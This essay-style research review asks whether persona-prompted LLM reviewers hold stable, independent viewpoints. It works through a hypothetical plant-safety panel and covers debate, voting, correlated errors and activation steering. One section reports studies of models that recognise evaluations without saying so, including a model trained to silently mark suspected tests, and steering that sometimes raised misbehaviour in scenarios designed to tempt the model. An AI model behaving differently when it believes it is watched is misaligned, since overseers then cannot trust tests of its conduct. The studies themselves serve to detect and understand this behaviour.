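Weatherhead and colleagues also asked for written decisions about a restaurant booking with conflicting reviews and a medicine about which social media contradicted medical advice. They coded 15 behaviours, and in every run the personas showed 8 to 11 of them at least 20 percentage points more often than people did. The assigned trait partly carried over to these new subjects. In all seven runs, personas assigned a higher level of the trait consulted regulators about the medicine more often, as more reflective people do. But in five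 runs they asked friends or family less often, whereas more reflective people ask more often. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing a stereotype of reflective behaviour, or following an assistant's habit of recommending official sources.

The five reviewers could fail in the same way. They might rank themselves plausibly on a questionnaire about caution, with the insurer near the top, and then all ask for the same certificate from the same regulator.

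Xu and colleagues report that opinions carried over to choices somewhat better. Their agents each voted for four of 13 public projects, and a team with more diverse survey answers spread its votes more widely than a less diverse one. But the two teams represented different sets of countries, so those countries' priorities may explain the difference.

### Argument and company

A stable viewpoint should respond to reasons but not to pressure, so the tester applies both in separate conversations. In one, the manager tells the insurer that the backup pump has its own generator. In another, the manager says only that the board is getting impatient. In a third, the manager asks for the answer again, which shows how often the verdict changes by chance. The insurer fails if it gives in to the board's impatience, as the models in Vishwarupe and colleagues' trial tended to do. It also fails if it ignores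 the generator, because it is then repeating an instruction instead of judging the plan.

An agent's viewpoint can also shift when it sees other agents' answers. When Xu and colleagues showed each agent the other four agents' survey answers before it answered again, every team they tried became less diverse, by 1.27 points on average. No team had returned to its starting level after five rounds. The drop is small, and the agents had not abandoned their roles, since most also moved slightly closer to the typical answer of their assigned country. Still, measuring a team's diversity when its members answer alone probably overstates how diverse it will be once they can see one another's work.

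The manager should therefore collect the five verdicts separately, then show the sceptic four approvals in one run and four rejections of the same plan in another. If the sceptic joins the majority both times, its approval adds nothing to the other four.

### Removing the voice

The insurer is recognisable largely by its vocabulary. To remove it, the tester has someone else, or another model, rewrite every answer in the same plain prose, without job titles or professional jargon. A judge who has read earlier answers from each reviewer then tries to match each new one to its reviewer. With five reviewers and forty answers, guessing gives eight correct matches on average, and 13 or more only about 4% of the time. In a stricter version, the reviewers only rank the same list of concerns, so there is no style to remove. If the judge's accuracy falls to chance, the reviewers differed mainly in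 how they wrote.

*Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim that needs this test. The researchers built an audience of ten simulated fans who chat while a person watches a recorded concert. Eleven people watched once with personas and once with ten agents that had none. The researchers cite how widely the agents varied in message count, message length, repetition, emojis and capital letters as direct evidence of "behaviorally distinct simulated participants". With personas, the busiest agent typically wrote 23 more messages than the quietest, compared with one more without them.

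None of these measures concerns a viewpoint. The persona prompts specified a chat style, so an agent that posted many emojis was following instructions. The agents without personas wrote at almost the maximum rate, about 32 messages each, which left hardly any room for their message counts to vary. A single call to the model also produced all ten agents' messages at each step. The largest effect size, 13.64, is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across sessions. It is so large partly because the same ten prompts and one video gave nearly the same result every time.

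The pilot contains some evidence that personas go beyond literal instructions. A fan described as a lurker who speaks up only for her favourite singer averaged 9.2 messages, while a newcomer told to "type rarely" averaged 30.8. Temperature probably doesn't explain the greater variety with personas, since the persona condition used a lower temperature (0.7) than the other condition (1.2). Kim and colleagues could test whether the fans had different tastes by having them choose between performances in a fixed answer format. The participants found the persona audience more natural but reported no greater connection or engagement.

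### Copies of one model and teams of different models

Running each reviewer as a separate agent doesn't add a viewpoint by itself. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), which introduces the OneFlow method, proves this for workflows whose agents all share a model b. At each step, the agent whose turn it is draws its message from b(· | pᵢ, h), where pᵢ is its role prompt and h is the text so far. A single agent that receives the same prompts and text in the same order draws from the same distributions. The two versions therefore produce the same distribution of transcripts if the tools are deterministic, the order of turns depends only on the visible text and the tools' results, and both versions sample in the same way.

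In experiments with GPT-4o mini, single-agent versions mostly scored within two points of the originals. The largest drop was from 72.1 to 68.4 on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The single agent saw the whole conversation, which separate agents don't have to. This might improve accuracy, but it would also let the insurer read the engineer's review before writing its own, so equal scores don't establish equal variety. The proof shows only that the number of agents makes no difference once the prompts and the text are fixed. It doesn't show whether the insurer's prompt and the engineer's prompt use different parts of the network.

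Using different models adds a modest amount of diversity. Xu and colleagues tried all 1.89 million ways of assigning their 18 models to the five countries. The most diverse mixed team scored 1.65 points above the best single-model team but was still about six points below the human figure. Part of that gain may come from differences between the models rather than between the cultures they represented. A tester can check this by swapping the models behind two reviewers. If the insurer starts judging as the engineer did, the viewpoint came from the model and the persona prompt contributed little.

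### Debate against repeated sampling

If several copies of one model held different viewpoints, arguing might improve their answers. But a debate also uses more attempts than a single answer does, and more attempts help on their own. The fair comparison is therefore with self-consistency, in which the tester draws the same number of answers independently and takes the majority.

Theory gives little reason to expect an advantage from debate when the agents differ only in their random draws, as they do in the setting of *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026). *Debate or Vote* (2025) models the average accuracy aₜ of an idealised version of such agents after round t as a martingale, so E[aₜ₊₁ | aₜ] = aₜ. Accuracy may rise or fall in a particular debate, but the expected change from another round is zero.

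Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. They compared nine answers from a debate (three agents over three rounds) with nine independent samples. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. In the last column, the three debaters had personas chosen to be as different as possible.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine samples and a vote | Debate with personas |
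|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |

Debate was clearly better than a single answer, but it did only as well as the vote or worse while using 3.4 times as many tokens, and the personas worsened debate's results.

Ferreira and colleagues then varied how different the personas were. They took each model's internal representations of fifty persona descriptions, measured the cosine similarities within every possible trio, and scored each trio by the determinant of its similarity matrix. More distinct personas score higher. If all three pairs have the same similarity s, the score is (1 − s)²(1 + 2s), which is 0.03 at s = 0.9 and 0.78 at s = 0.3. Compared with debate without personas, trios of near-duplicates lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.3 points on the three tasks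 in the table. More distinct trios did less harm, but the distance between personas had almost no correlation with how often the agents disagreed in the first round (−0.01 on average).

Debate does sometimes beat sampling. *MADIAVE* (2025) had GPT-4o agents infer product attributes that descriptions left implicit. With ten calls for each method, debate was right 87.9% of the time, a majority vote 86.7% and a single run 85.7%. The largest model that Ferreira and colleagues tested, Llama-4-Scout, also did better on two tasks with a persona debate than with sampling, so personas may hurt performance less in stronger models.

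When debating, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. But a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models was on average 1.04 points more accurate than their debate. Using different models helped, but voting provided that benefit without any discussion.

Some debate transcripts grew too long for the space allotted to the models, which then returned empty answers. In one comparison, this made debate look 1.84 points worse than sampling, but enlarging the space reduced the gap to 0.06 points. Anyone who tests a panel over many rounds should check for empty answers before concluding that its viewpoints collapsed.

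### Passing without separate viewpoints

A reviewer could pass every test so far by imitation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins like the present one and gives the next line. The machine would converse as well as a person up to that length, although it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

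Block accepted that nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many possible conversations, but his argument only needs the machine to be possible in principle. A test battery is much smaller than the set of all conversations. Two hundred fixed questions for five reviewers need only a thousand stored answers, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model on them. New questions make this harder, because plans that vary in just twenty yes-or-no features come in 1,048,576 versions. Wide and unpredictable testing can therefore make lookup implausible, but it can't rule out a single process that has learned from human writing how insurers judge things.

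Testing every possible input would not settle the matter either. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers converted it to a standard layered form, then trained a second network with the same layout from random weights, using the usual method of small corrections, until its picture was effectively identical.

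Kumar and colleagues then displayed each neuron's activity across all the pixels as an image and varied individual weights to see how the skull changed. In the first network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and single weights controlled features such as the height of the mouth. In the second, the layers were a patchwork that became symmetrical only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They call the second pattern a fractured, entangled representation because the network splits one concept among separate pieces, and parts that should be independent interfere with one another. They also tried another way of reading the second network's activity and found no hidden order.

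These are tiny networks, and extending the results to language models relies mostly on analogy. Kumar and colleagues give a suggestive example from GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. This rewording test detected a difference in how the model did arithmetic. They expect such signs to become harder to find as models improve, even if the fractures remain.

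In the skull example, the trained network used largely separate machinery for the two halves of a face, even though the halves look almost the same. A network playing five reviewers could likewise reach the same verdict through five separate mechanisms, so agreement among the reviewers does not prove that the network has only one way of judging.

### When the model recognises a test

Behavioural tests also assume that a model behaves during the test as it will afterwards. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the testers asked after a conversation whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.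 A tester who only searched the text for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

To study models' unstated awareness of being tested, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to a standard multiple-choice knowledge test, but in only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that is also an evaluation, and in 14.8% of ordinary conversations. The model was apparently reacting to exam-like features. Tools that read its activations could not reliably predict which answers would contain the sign.

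*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises another study, of 37 open-weight models, that reached a similar conclusion. Whether those models detected an evaluation depended largely on the benchmark's format. A questionnaire of reworded items about caution looks very much like an exam, so old safety plans mixed in with the reviewers' normal work would make a better test.

Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which voiced awareness of being tested had limited effect on models' benchmark behaviour. But it also cites work by Aranguri and Bloom in which such awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment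 in which researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing such awareness. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

These experiments give the manager a reason to compare the insurer's test answers with its everyday ones. But they measured safety behaviour, not the stability of personas, so they don't establish that a model would play an insurer consistently in a test and let the character lapse at work.

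### Refuting stability and narrowing the explanations

Behavioural tests are better at refuting a viewpoint's stability than at confirming it. If the insurer's verdict changes with the wording much more than it varies at random, the viewpoint isn't stable, whatever the network contains. If sixty independent trials produce no reversal, the tester can be 95% confident that the reversal rate is below about 5%, but only for questions like the ones asked. Sixty rewordings of one question provide much weaker evidence than sixty independent trials, because they are likely to succeed or fail together.

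The pattern of passes and failures also narrows the possible explanations. If the insurer keeps its verdict through every rewording and resists the impatient board, but divides its inspection hours exactly as the plain assistant does, the persona prompt has probably changed what the model writes about caution but not its priorities. If the insurer's choices do differ, and a judge can still recognise them with the insurer's vocabulary removed, neither style nor a recited self-description is enough to explain the result. The result could still come from one process that predicts well what an insurer would do, or from separate structure for the insurer's way of judging.

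## Measuring whether viewpoints and models fail together

Even a stable insurer persona adds little protection if it misses the same flaws as the engineer. To test the fifth claim, that the two fail independently, the manager needs cases with known answers. Suppose the company has 200 old plans whose flaws later came to light, and the insurer and the engineer each approve 40 of them. If their errors were independent, they would both approve about 8 plans. If they both approve 24, their errors coincide three times as often as expected.

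### Why shared errors matter more than shared right answers

Two reviewers may both approve a sound plan simply because it is sound, so competent reviewers often agree even if they have nothing else in common. Two independent reviewers who are each right 90% of the time give the same yes-or-no verdict on 82% of plans (0.9² + 0.1²), while two who are each right half the time agree on only 50%. A tester who looked only at raw agreement would conclude that the more accurate pair is less diverse, even though both pairs are independent.

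A shared error suggests a common cause, such as the same training texts, a misleading sentence in the plan or a flaw that is hard for anyone to spot. The evidence is stronger when there are several ways to be wrong. If reviewers pick a plan's main weakness from four options, two who err independently and at random will pick the same wrong option only a third of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HELM (71 models) and Hugging Face (349 models). The average was 60% on HELM, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random choice. A Google model and one from the company Writer had no publicly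 stated connection, yet they chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for these factors. Part of this link with accuracy may be a selection effect. The questions that two strong models both get wrong are mainly those with a tempting wrong answer, while two weak models both miss all sorts of questions. Strong models would therefore often give the same wrong answer even if they had not become more alike.

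Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They started from error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. If two models with 90% accuracy agree on 91% of yes-or-no questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Their own version, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the probability that each model gives to each option.

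Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they conclude that difficulty is not a significant confounder for the trend. This weakens the selection explanation but doesn't remove it, because CAPA's baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen.

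Researchers in image recognition have argued that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes. If that is right, two models whose mistakes differ by more than sampling noise probably have different mechanisms. Similar mistakes are much weaker evidence of similar mechanisms, since models that work quite differently can learn the same misconception from the same texts.

Shared errors directly weaken one model's checks on another, because a judge without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially related ones. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. But Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions,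 scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, all nine judges tended to favour models similar to themselves, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were independent and random. Some of these shared rejections are presumably correct, since a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. The 20% therefore includes both shared correct judgements and shared errors, which makes it hard to interpret for the same reason as raw agreement.

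### The effective number

The manager can convert an error correlation into a number of reviewers. Mark each of a reviewer's verdicts 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let r be the average correlation between two reviewers' lists. The effective number of N reviewers is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

If each reviewer's error has variance σ², the average of N independent errors has variance σ²/N. If every pair of errors correlates at r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The effective number is the number of independent reviewers whose average would have the same variance as this correlated average, so it equals N when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for respondents who resemble one another, such as members of one household.

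For two reviewers with the same error rate e, r is (b − e²)/(e(1 − e)), where b is the share of cases that both get wrong. The insurer and the engineer each approve 20% of the flawed plans, and 12% are approved by both, so r is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5. If every pair on the panel has this r, the five reviewers are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent ones.

Enlarging the panel hardly helps once r is high. Ten forecasters with r = 0.679 have an effective number of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.679) = 10/7.11, or about 1.4. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 1.47 here, so a thousand such forecasters would be little better than ten. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations among 13 judges of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which limit the effective number to about 2.0 and 1.4.

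*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the formula for this number describes the averaging of standardised errors, and that it gives an exact ratio of variances for raw errors only if they all have the same variance. The formula also requires every component to be sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If five reviewers approve every flawed plan, their errors don't vary, so r is undefined even though the panel is useless. The average correlation between pairs also doesn't determine how often the whole panel fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that such failures were more common than the average correlation implied.

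A panel with a low effective number of independent votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than every member. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, equivalent to 2.18 votes, did not meaningfully beat its best judge. Panels with similar effective numbers can differ in usefulness because the result also depends on how accurate the members are and which cases they get wrong.

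### Ten forecasters from one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.679 between separate runs of the same model, averaged over four small models. Each question offered one right and one wrong answer from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. The researchers caution that this focus on misconceptions may itself raise the correlation.

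Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B also traded in a prediction market, where agents bet on answers and the price serves as the group's probability. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Market accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% as the number of agents varied from 5 to 40.

Post-training seems to be part of the cause. Begin and colleagues compared the Tulu 3 models before and after direct preference optimisation, a step that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Accuracy in the larger model also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%, so a company that chose the more accurate version would also get the one whose additional copies add less.

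For copies of one model, r is the variance across questions of p(x), the chance that a single run goes wrong, divided by e(1 − e), so it mostly measures how consistent the model is from run to run. Raising the temperature lowers r just by adding noise. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.5, r fell from 0.845 to 0.213 and accuracy dropped from 71.2% to 61.9%. The effective number of independent agents in the panel of ten rose from 1.16 to 3.43, so the less accurate panel was rated about three times as diverse.

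Role prompts did better than noise. Ten agents with roles such as sceptic, Bayesian and domain expert had a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.60 for identical agents, and the effective number rose from 1.57 to 2.05 with no loss of accuracy. Mixing two model families, Llama and Qwen2.5, lowered the correlation to 0.40. Neither change came close to producing ten independent forecasters, but on these questions persona prompts provided most of the independence that a second model family did, a better result than most of the debate experiments would suggest.

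In another of their conditions, some agents were told to bet against the truth, and their errors correlated at −0.33 with those of the honest agents. Prompts alone produced this negative correlation, so a low correlation is not enough to show that agents have different knowledge. An agent that bets against the answer it believes uses the same knowledge as an honest agent and reverses the conclusion. The manager could likewise lower the panel's correlation by telling the sceptic to reject whatever seems sound, without adding anyone who understands the wiring.

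### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help depends on the comparison. The fifteen models averaged 74.6%, almost ten points below the vote, and only four models beat it. Someone who cannot tell in advance which model is best would still gain from voting. Shared errors prevented a much larger gain. Fifteen independent answerers who are each right 75% of the time would have a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

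At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group collectively knows the answers and that voting fails to recover them. With four options per question, fifteen independent random guessers would include at least one right answer on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions. The models were not guessing at random, but a single right answer among fifteen can still be luck.

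Every model got five questions wrong. Manrique and colleagues classified two of these as having "both" or "none" as the right answer, one as depending on a document missing from the prompt, one as ambiguous and one as concerning a contested doctrine. A sixth question, which only one model got right, had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Fifteen models with nothing in common might well have failed on these questions too.

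### What counts as independent

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that measuring how much models depend on one another requires first choosing what independence would look like. The usual independence baseline uses only each model's overall accuracy and ignores that some questions are harder than others, which can make independent models appear dependent.

Suppose two models are each right on 95% of easy items and 45% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so that both are right 70% of the time overall. Based on overall accuracy alone, they would be expected to agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of items. But if they answer independently within each group, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the easy items and 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of the hard ones, for an average of 70.5%. The extra 12.5 percentage points of agreement come entirely from the difference in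 difficulty between the two groups.

The effective number has the same problem. These two models are both wrong on 15.25% of the items, compared with 9% under the accuracy-only baseline, which makes r about 0.30. Ten such models would have an effective number of 2.7. A panel can therefore have an effective number not far from that of the nine judges even if its models share no training data or misconceptions.

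Jo and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on HELM and Hugging Face leaderboard data similar to Kim and colleagues'. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. They then measured how strongly the models' deviations from these predictions were correlated. When they treated every question as equally difficult, the correlations were high, as in the earlier studies. When they let difficulty vary, most of the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

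Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so their analysis also accounted for how tempting each wrong answer was. It can therefore explain even the matching wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found. This result and Goel and colleagues' view that difficulty is not a significant confounder could both be right, because they address different questions. Goel and colleagues asked whether difficulty explains why similarity rises with accuracy, while Jo and colleagues asked how much of the similarity itself difficulty can explain.

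The right baseline depends on what the manager wants to know. If the plant will keep producing difficult plans, safety depends on how often two reviewers miss the same flaw, whether because of difficulty or shared training. The accuracy-only baseline suits that purpose. If the manager wants to know whether the insurer has its own way of judging, the baseline should account for difficulty, which can make reviewers miss the same flaw even when they judge differently.

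A richer baseline is not always better, though. Jo and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that for any pattern of joint successes and failures, some baseline reproduces the pattern exactly while treating the models as independent, provided it includes enough hidden properties of the items. Suppose two reviewers always succeed or fail together, and the baseline treats whether they both get a plan right or both get it wrong as a property of the plan. Within each of these two groups of plans, every result is certain, so no dependence remains to explain. For m models, 2ᵐ kinds of item are always enough, one for each possible pattern of right and wrong.

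Such a baseline only restates the results, and milder versions partly do the same. When Jo and colleagues added more dimensions of ability and difficulty to their model, the unexplained correlations moved towards zero. A developer who wants to report that five personas are independent could therefore keep adding properties to the baseline until the results appear to show it.

### How a uniform population hides its uniformity

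Evaluators usually don't know how difficult a question is, so they estimate difficulty from the models' own results. If those models are too alike, this can hide the correlations between them. In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The forests had much the same strengths and weaknesses, but when Jo and colleagues analysed them without other models and adjusted for difficulty, the correlations between them looked like noise.

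They then added two logistic regressions, 15 small neural networks and 25 artificial models whose successes were independent of every other model's. As the population grew more varied, the correlations among the forests became visible. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM seemed uncorrelated when analyzed on their own, but increasingly correlated as other companies' models were added.

If every forest gets an item wrong, the item looks hard, unless other kinds of model get it right, in which case the failure looks like a weakness of forests. Similarly, if all five reviewers miss the shared circuit, a difficulty estimate based only on their verdicts will rate the plan as hard, and the correlation between their errors will not appear in the results. It would appear if the estimate also included the verdict of an electrician who spots the problem in a minute.

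Jo and colleagues therefore leave two explanations open for HELM. Its models may be independent after allowing for difficulty, or they may be so similar that the data cannot reveal their dependence. For the Hugging Face leaderboard, they conclude more firmly that the models share some dependence that difficulty cannot explain. When they let ability vary in two dimensions, the models fell into two clusters that did not match overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. The clusters lined up better with developer and model family.

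They advise evaluators to begin with a varied set of models and questions and to justify the choice. Evaluators should then decide which factors the baseline may account for, such as ability, difficulty or a common architecture, and base that decision on a theory of how the answers arise rather than on what fits the data best. A conclusion is defensible if every reasonable baseline leads to it. Otherwise, the evaluator should look for the reason the conclusions differ, as Jo and colleagues did with the clusters.

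For the review panel, the manager could ask several human engineers to rate how hard each flaw is to find, then report the error correlation across all the plans and among plans with similar ratings. Human ratings have the advantage of coming from outside the population of models, but they commit the manager to a particular group of humans, which Jo and colleagues mention as a drawback of human baselines in general.

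### Predicting shared errors from other writing

All of these measures need questions with known answers, which a company may not have for its own work. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether ordinary text from two models can predict how often the models will fail together on other tasks. They use "generative-process diversity" to mean differences between the processes that could produce the text, rather than differences in what the text means.

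They estimate it with a compression program, which shortens a text by exploiting its regularities. Two texts with the same regularities take up less space compressed together than compressed separately. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the normalised compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

Suppose x compresses to 400 bytes and y to 500. If the two together compress to 700 bytes, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they have nothing in common and need the full 900 bytes, the distance is 1. For two copies of the same text, it is close to 0.

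This distance also depends on how often each character appears in a text, so heavy use of digits or punctuation affects it. Tieman and Markou added a permutation control to separate this effect from that of character order. They shuffled the bytes of each response 20 times, which changes their order but not their frequencies, and measured the distances between the shuffled texts. For each prompt, they used the shuffled distances to predict the real ones and kept only the remainder. A positive remainder means that two models' texts differ more in their sequence than their mix of characters would suggest.

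The control reversed the sign of the correlation. Among models of similar capability, shared failure was slightly higher when the raw distance was larger (a correlation of +0.101) and when the distance between shuffled texts was larger (+0.150), but lower when the distance remaining after the control was larger (−0.148).

Each of 38 models wrote 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from the Artificial Hivemind study. The same models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For every pair of models, Tieman and Markou calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of all the pairings of runs in which at least one model was wrong. They corrected this for chance by using the other 36 models to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong answer.

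The rank correlation between compression distance and shared failure averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjustment for similarity in meaning and the two models' accuracy, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The chance-corrected rate of shared failure fell from 0.167 for the pairs of models closest in compression distance to 0.086 for the most distant. When the same pairs were sorted by distance in meaning, the rate barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.139. The prompts were unrelated to the benchmarks, so the models were not just repeating the same answers in both places.

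The effect is small, however. A correlation of −0.216 corresponds to about 5% of the variation in rank that remains after the adjustments. The interval excluded zero on only four of the ten individual benchmarks. The interval for the average is calculated as if the benchmarks were ten separate results, but all ten depend on the same 38 models and the same set of distances. The ten negative estimates are therefore weaker confirmation than ten independent ones would be.

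Compression distance is also strongly correlated with distance in meaning (rank correlation 0.789), so adjusting for one leaves less than 40% of the variation in the other. Without adjustment for compression distance, greater distance in meaning was associated with less shared failure (−0.148, interval −0.245 to −0.050). With that adjustment, it was associated with more shared failure (+0.160). Such reversals often occur when an analysis includes two nearly interchangeable measures, so Tieman and Markou warn against reading the positive estimate as evidence that semantic diversity is harmful. The negative estimate is probably safer, but it depends on how the analysis handles capability, and it shrank to −0.026 with a simple linear adjustment.

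Their chance correction also has the gap that Jo and colleagues describe. It accounts for tempting wrong answers, but it calculates how often both models should be wrong by chance from their overall error rates, as if every question were equally hard. So some of the shared failure that compression distance predicts could come from the same questions being hard for both models.

Tieman and Markou do not claim to recover what a network computes. They point out that a finite set of outputs does not identify a unique mechanism, and the distance may reflect the weights, the post-training, the prompt or the sampling settings. They compared whole models, not personas. If one model played both an insurer told to write flowing paragraphs and an engineer told to write terse lists, the two would probably be far apart by this measure. Nobody has tested whether that distance would make them less likely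 to approve the same flawed plan.

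## Looking for separate viewpoints inside the network

Someone who can read and change a network's activations can directly test whether it represents the insurer and the engineer separately (claim 3) and whether those representations cause each one's judgements (claim 4). This requires a model with public weights or the developer's help.

### Finding and comparing directions

The tester first asks each reviewer, and the model with no persona, the same questions about the same plans. For every response, the tester records the residual stream at one layer. The residual stream holds a list of numbers for each token, which every layer reads from and adds to. The tester averages these lists over the tokens to get one list per response. The insurer's direction is the average list for the insurer's responses minus the average list for the responses with no persona, and the same subtraction gives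 the engineer's direction. Researchers call this a difference in means.

Cosine similarity, the measure that testers use on embeddings, also compares two directions a and b:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. Suppose the network had only two activations, and the insurer's direction were (5, 0) and the engineer's (4, 3). Both have length 5, so the cosine is (5 × 4 + 0 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.8. Most of the engineer's direction just repeats the insurer's. Subtracting the repeated part, (4, 0), leaves (0, 3), which is what the engineer's direction adds.

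Interpreting a cosine requires both a low and a high baseline. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, has 3,584 numbers in its residual stream. Two random directions in that many dimensions almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05, so a cosine of 0.2 is a real overlap. For the high baseline, the tester splits the insurer's responses in half and computes a direction from each half. If those two directions have a cosine of only 0.8, then a cosine of 0.8 between the insurer's direction and the engineer's, computed from samples of the same size, is no evidence that they differ.

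Even clearly different directions don't show separate processes. For example, a program could estimate a plan's risk and reject the plan if the estimate is above a limit. The persona prompt sets this limit low for the insurer and high for the engineer. The stored limit differs between the two reviewers, and changing it changes their verdicts, but the same code estimates the risk for both. If that code doesn't account for electrical circuits, both reviewers will miss the circuit that the pumps share.

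A direction can also reflect vocabulary, since insurers write about liability and engineers about pressure. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) checks for a related problem by separating the activations into a persona part and a content part, then testing whether a classifier can still identify the persona from the content part. If it can, the separation is incomplete.

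The tester then intervenes by steering or ablation. Steering adds αv to the activations h, where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and shows whether the direction can produce a viewpoint. Kim, Lai and colleagues also used steering in their society-of-thought study. Ablation subtracts the component of h along v, which shows whether the model relies on that direction to produce the viewpoint. Both methods can give false positives, so it helps to try them first on models whose structure is known.

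### Values with and without a prompt

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied much of this procedure to the ten values in Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which include benevolence, security and power. They wanted to know whether a model uses the same mechanism to express a value unprompted as when told to.

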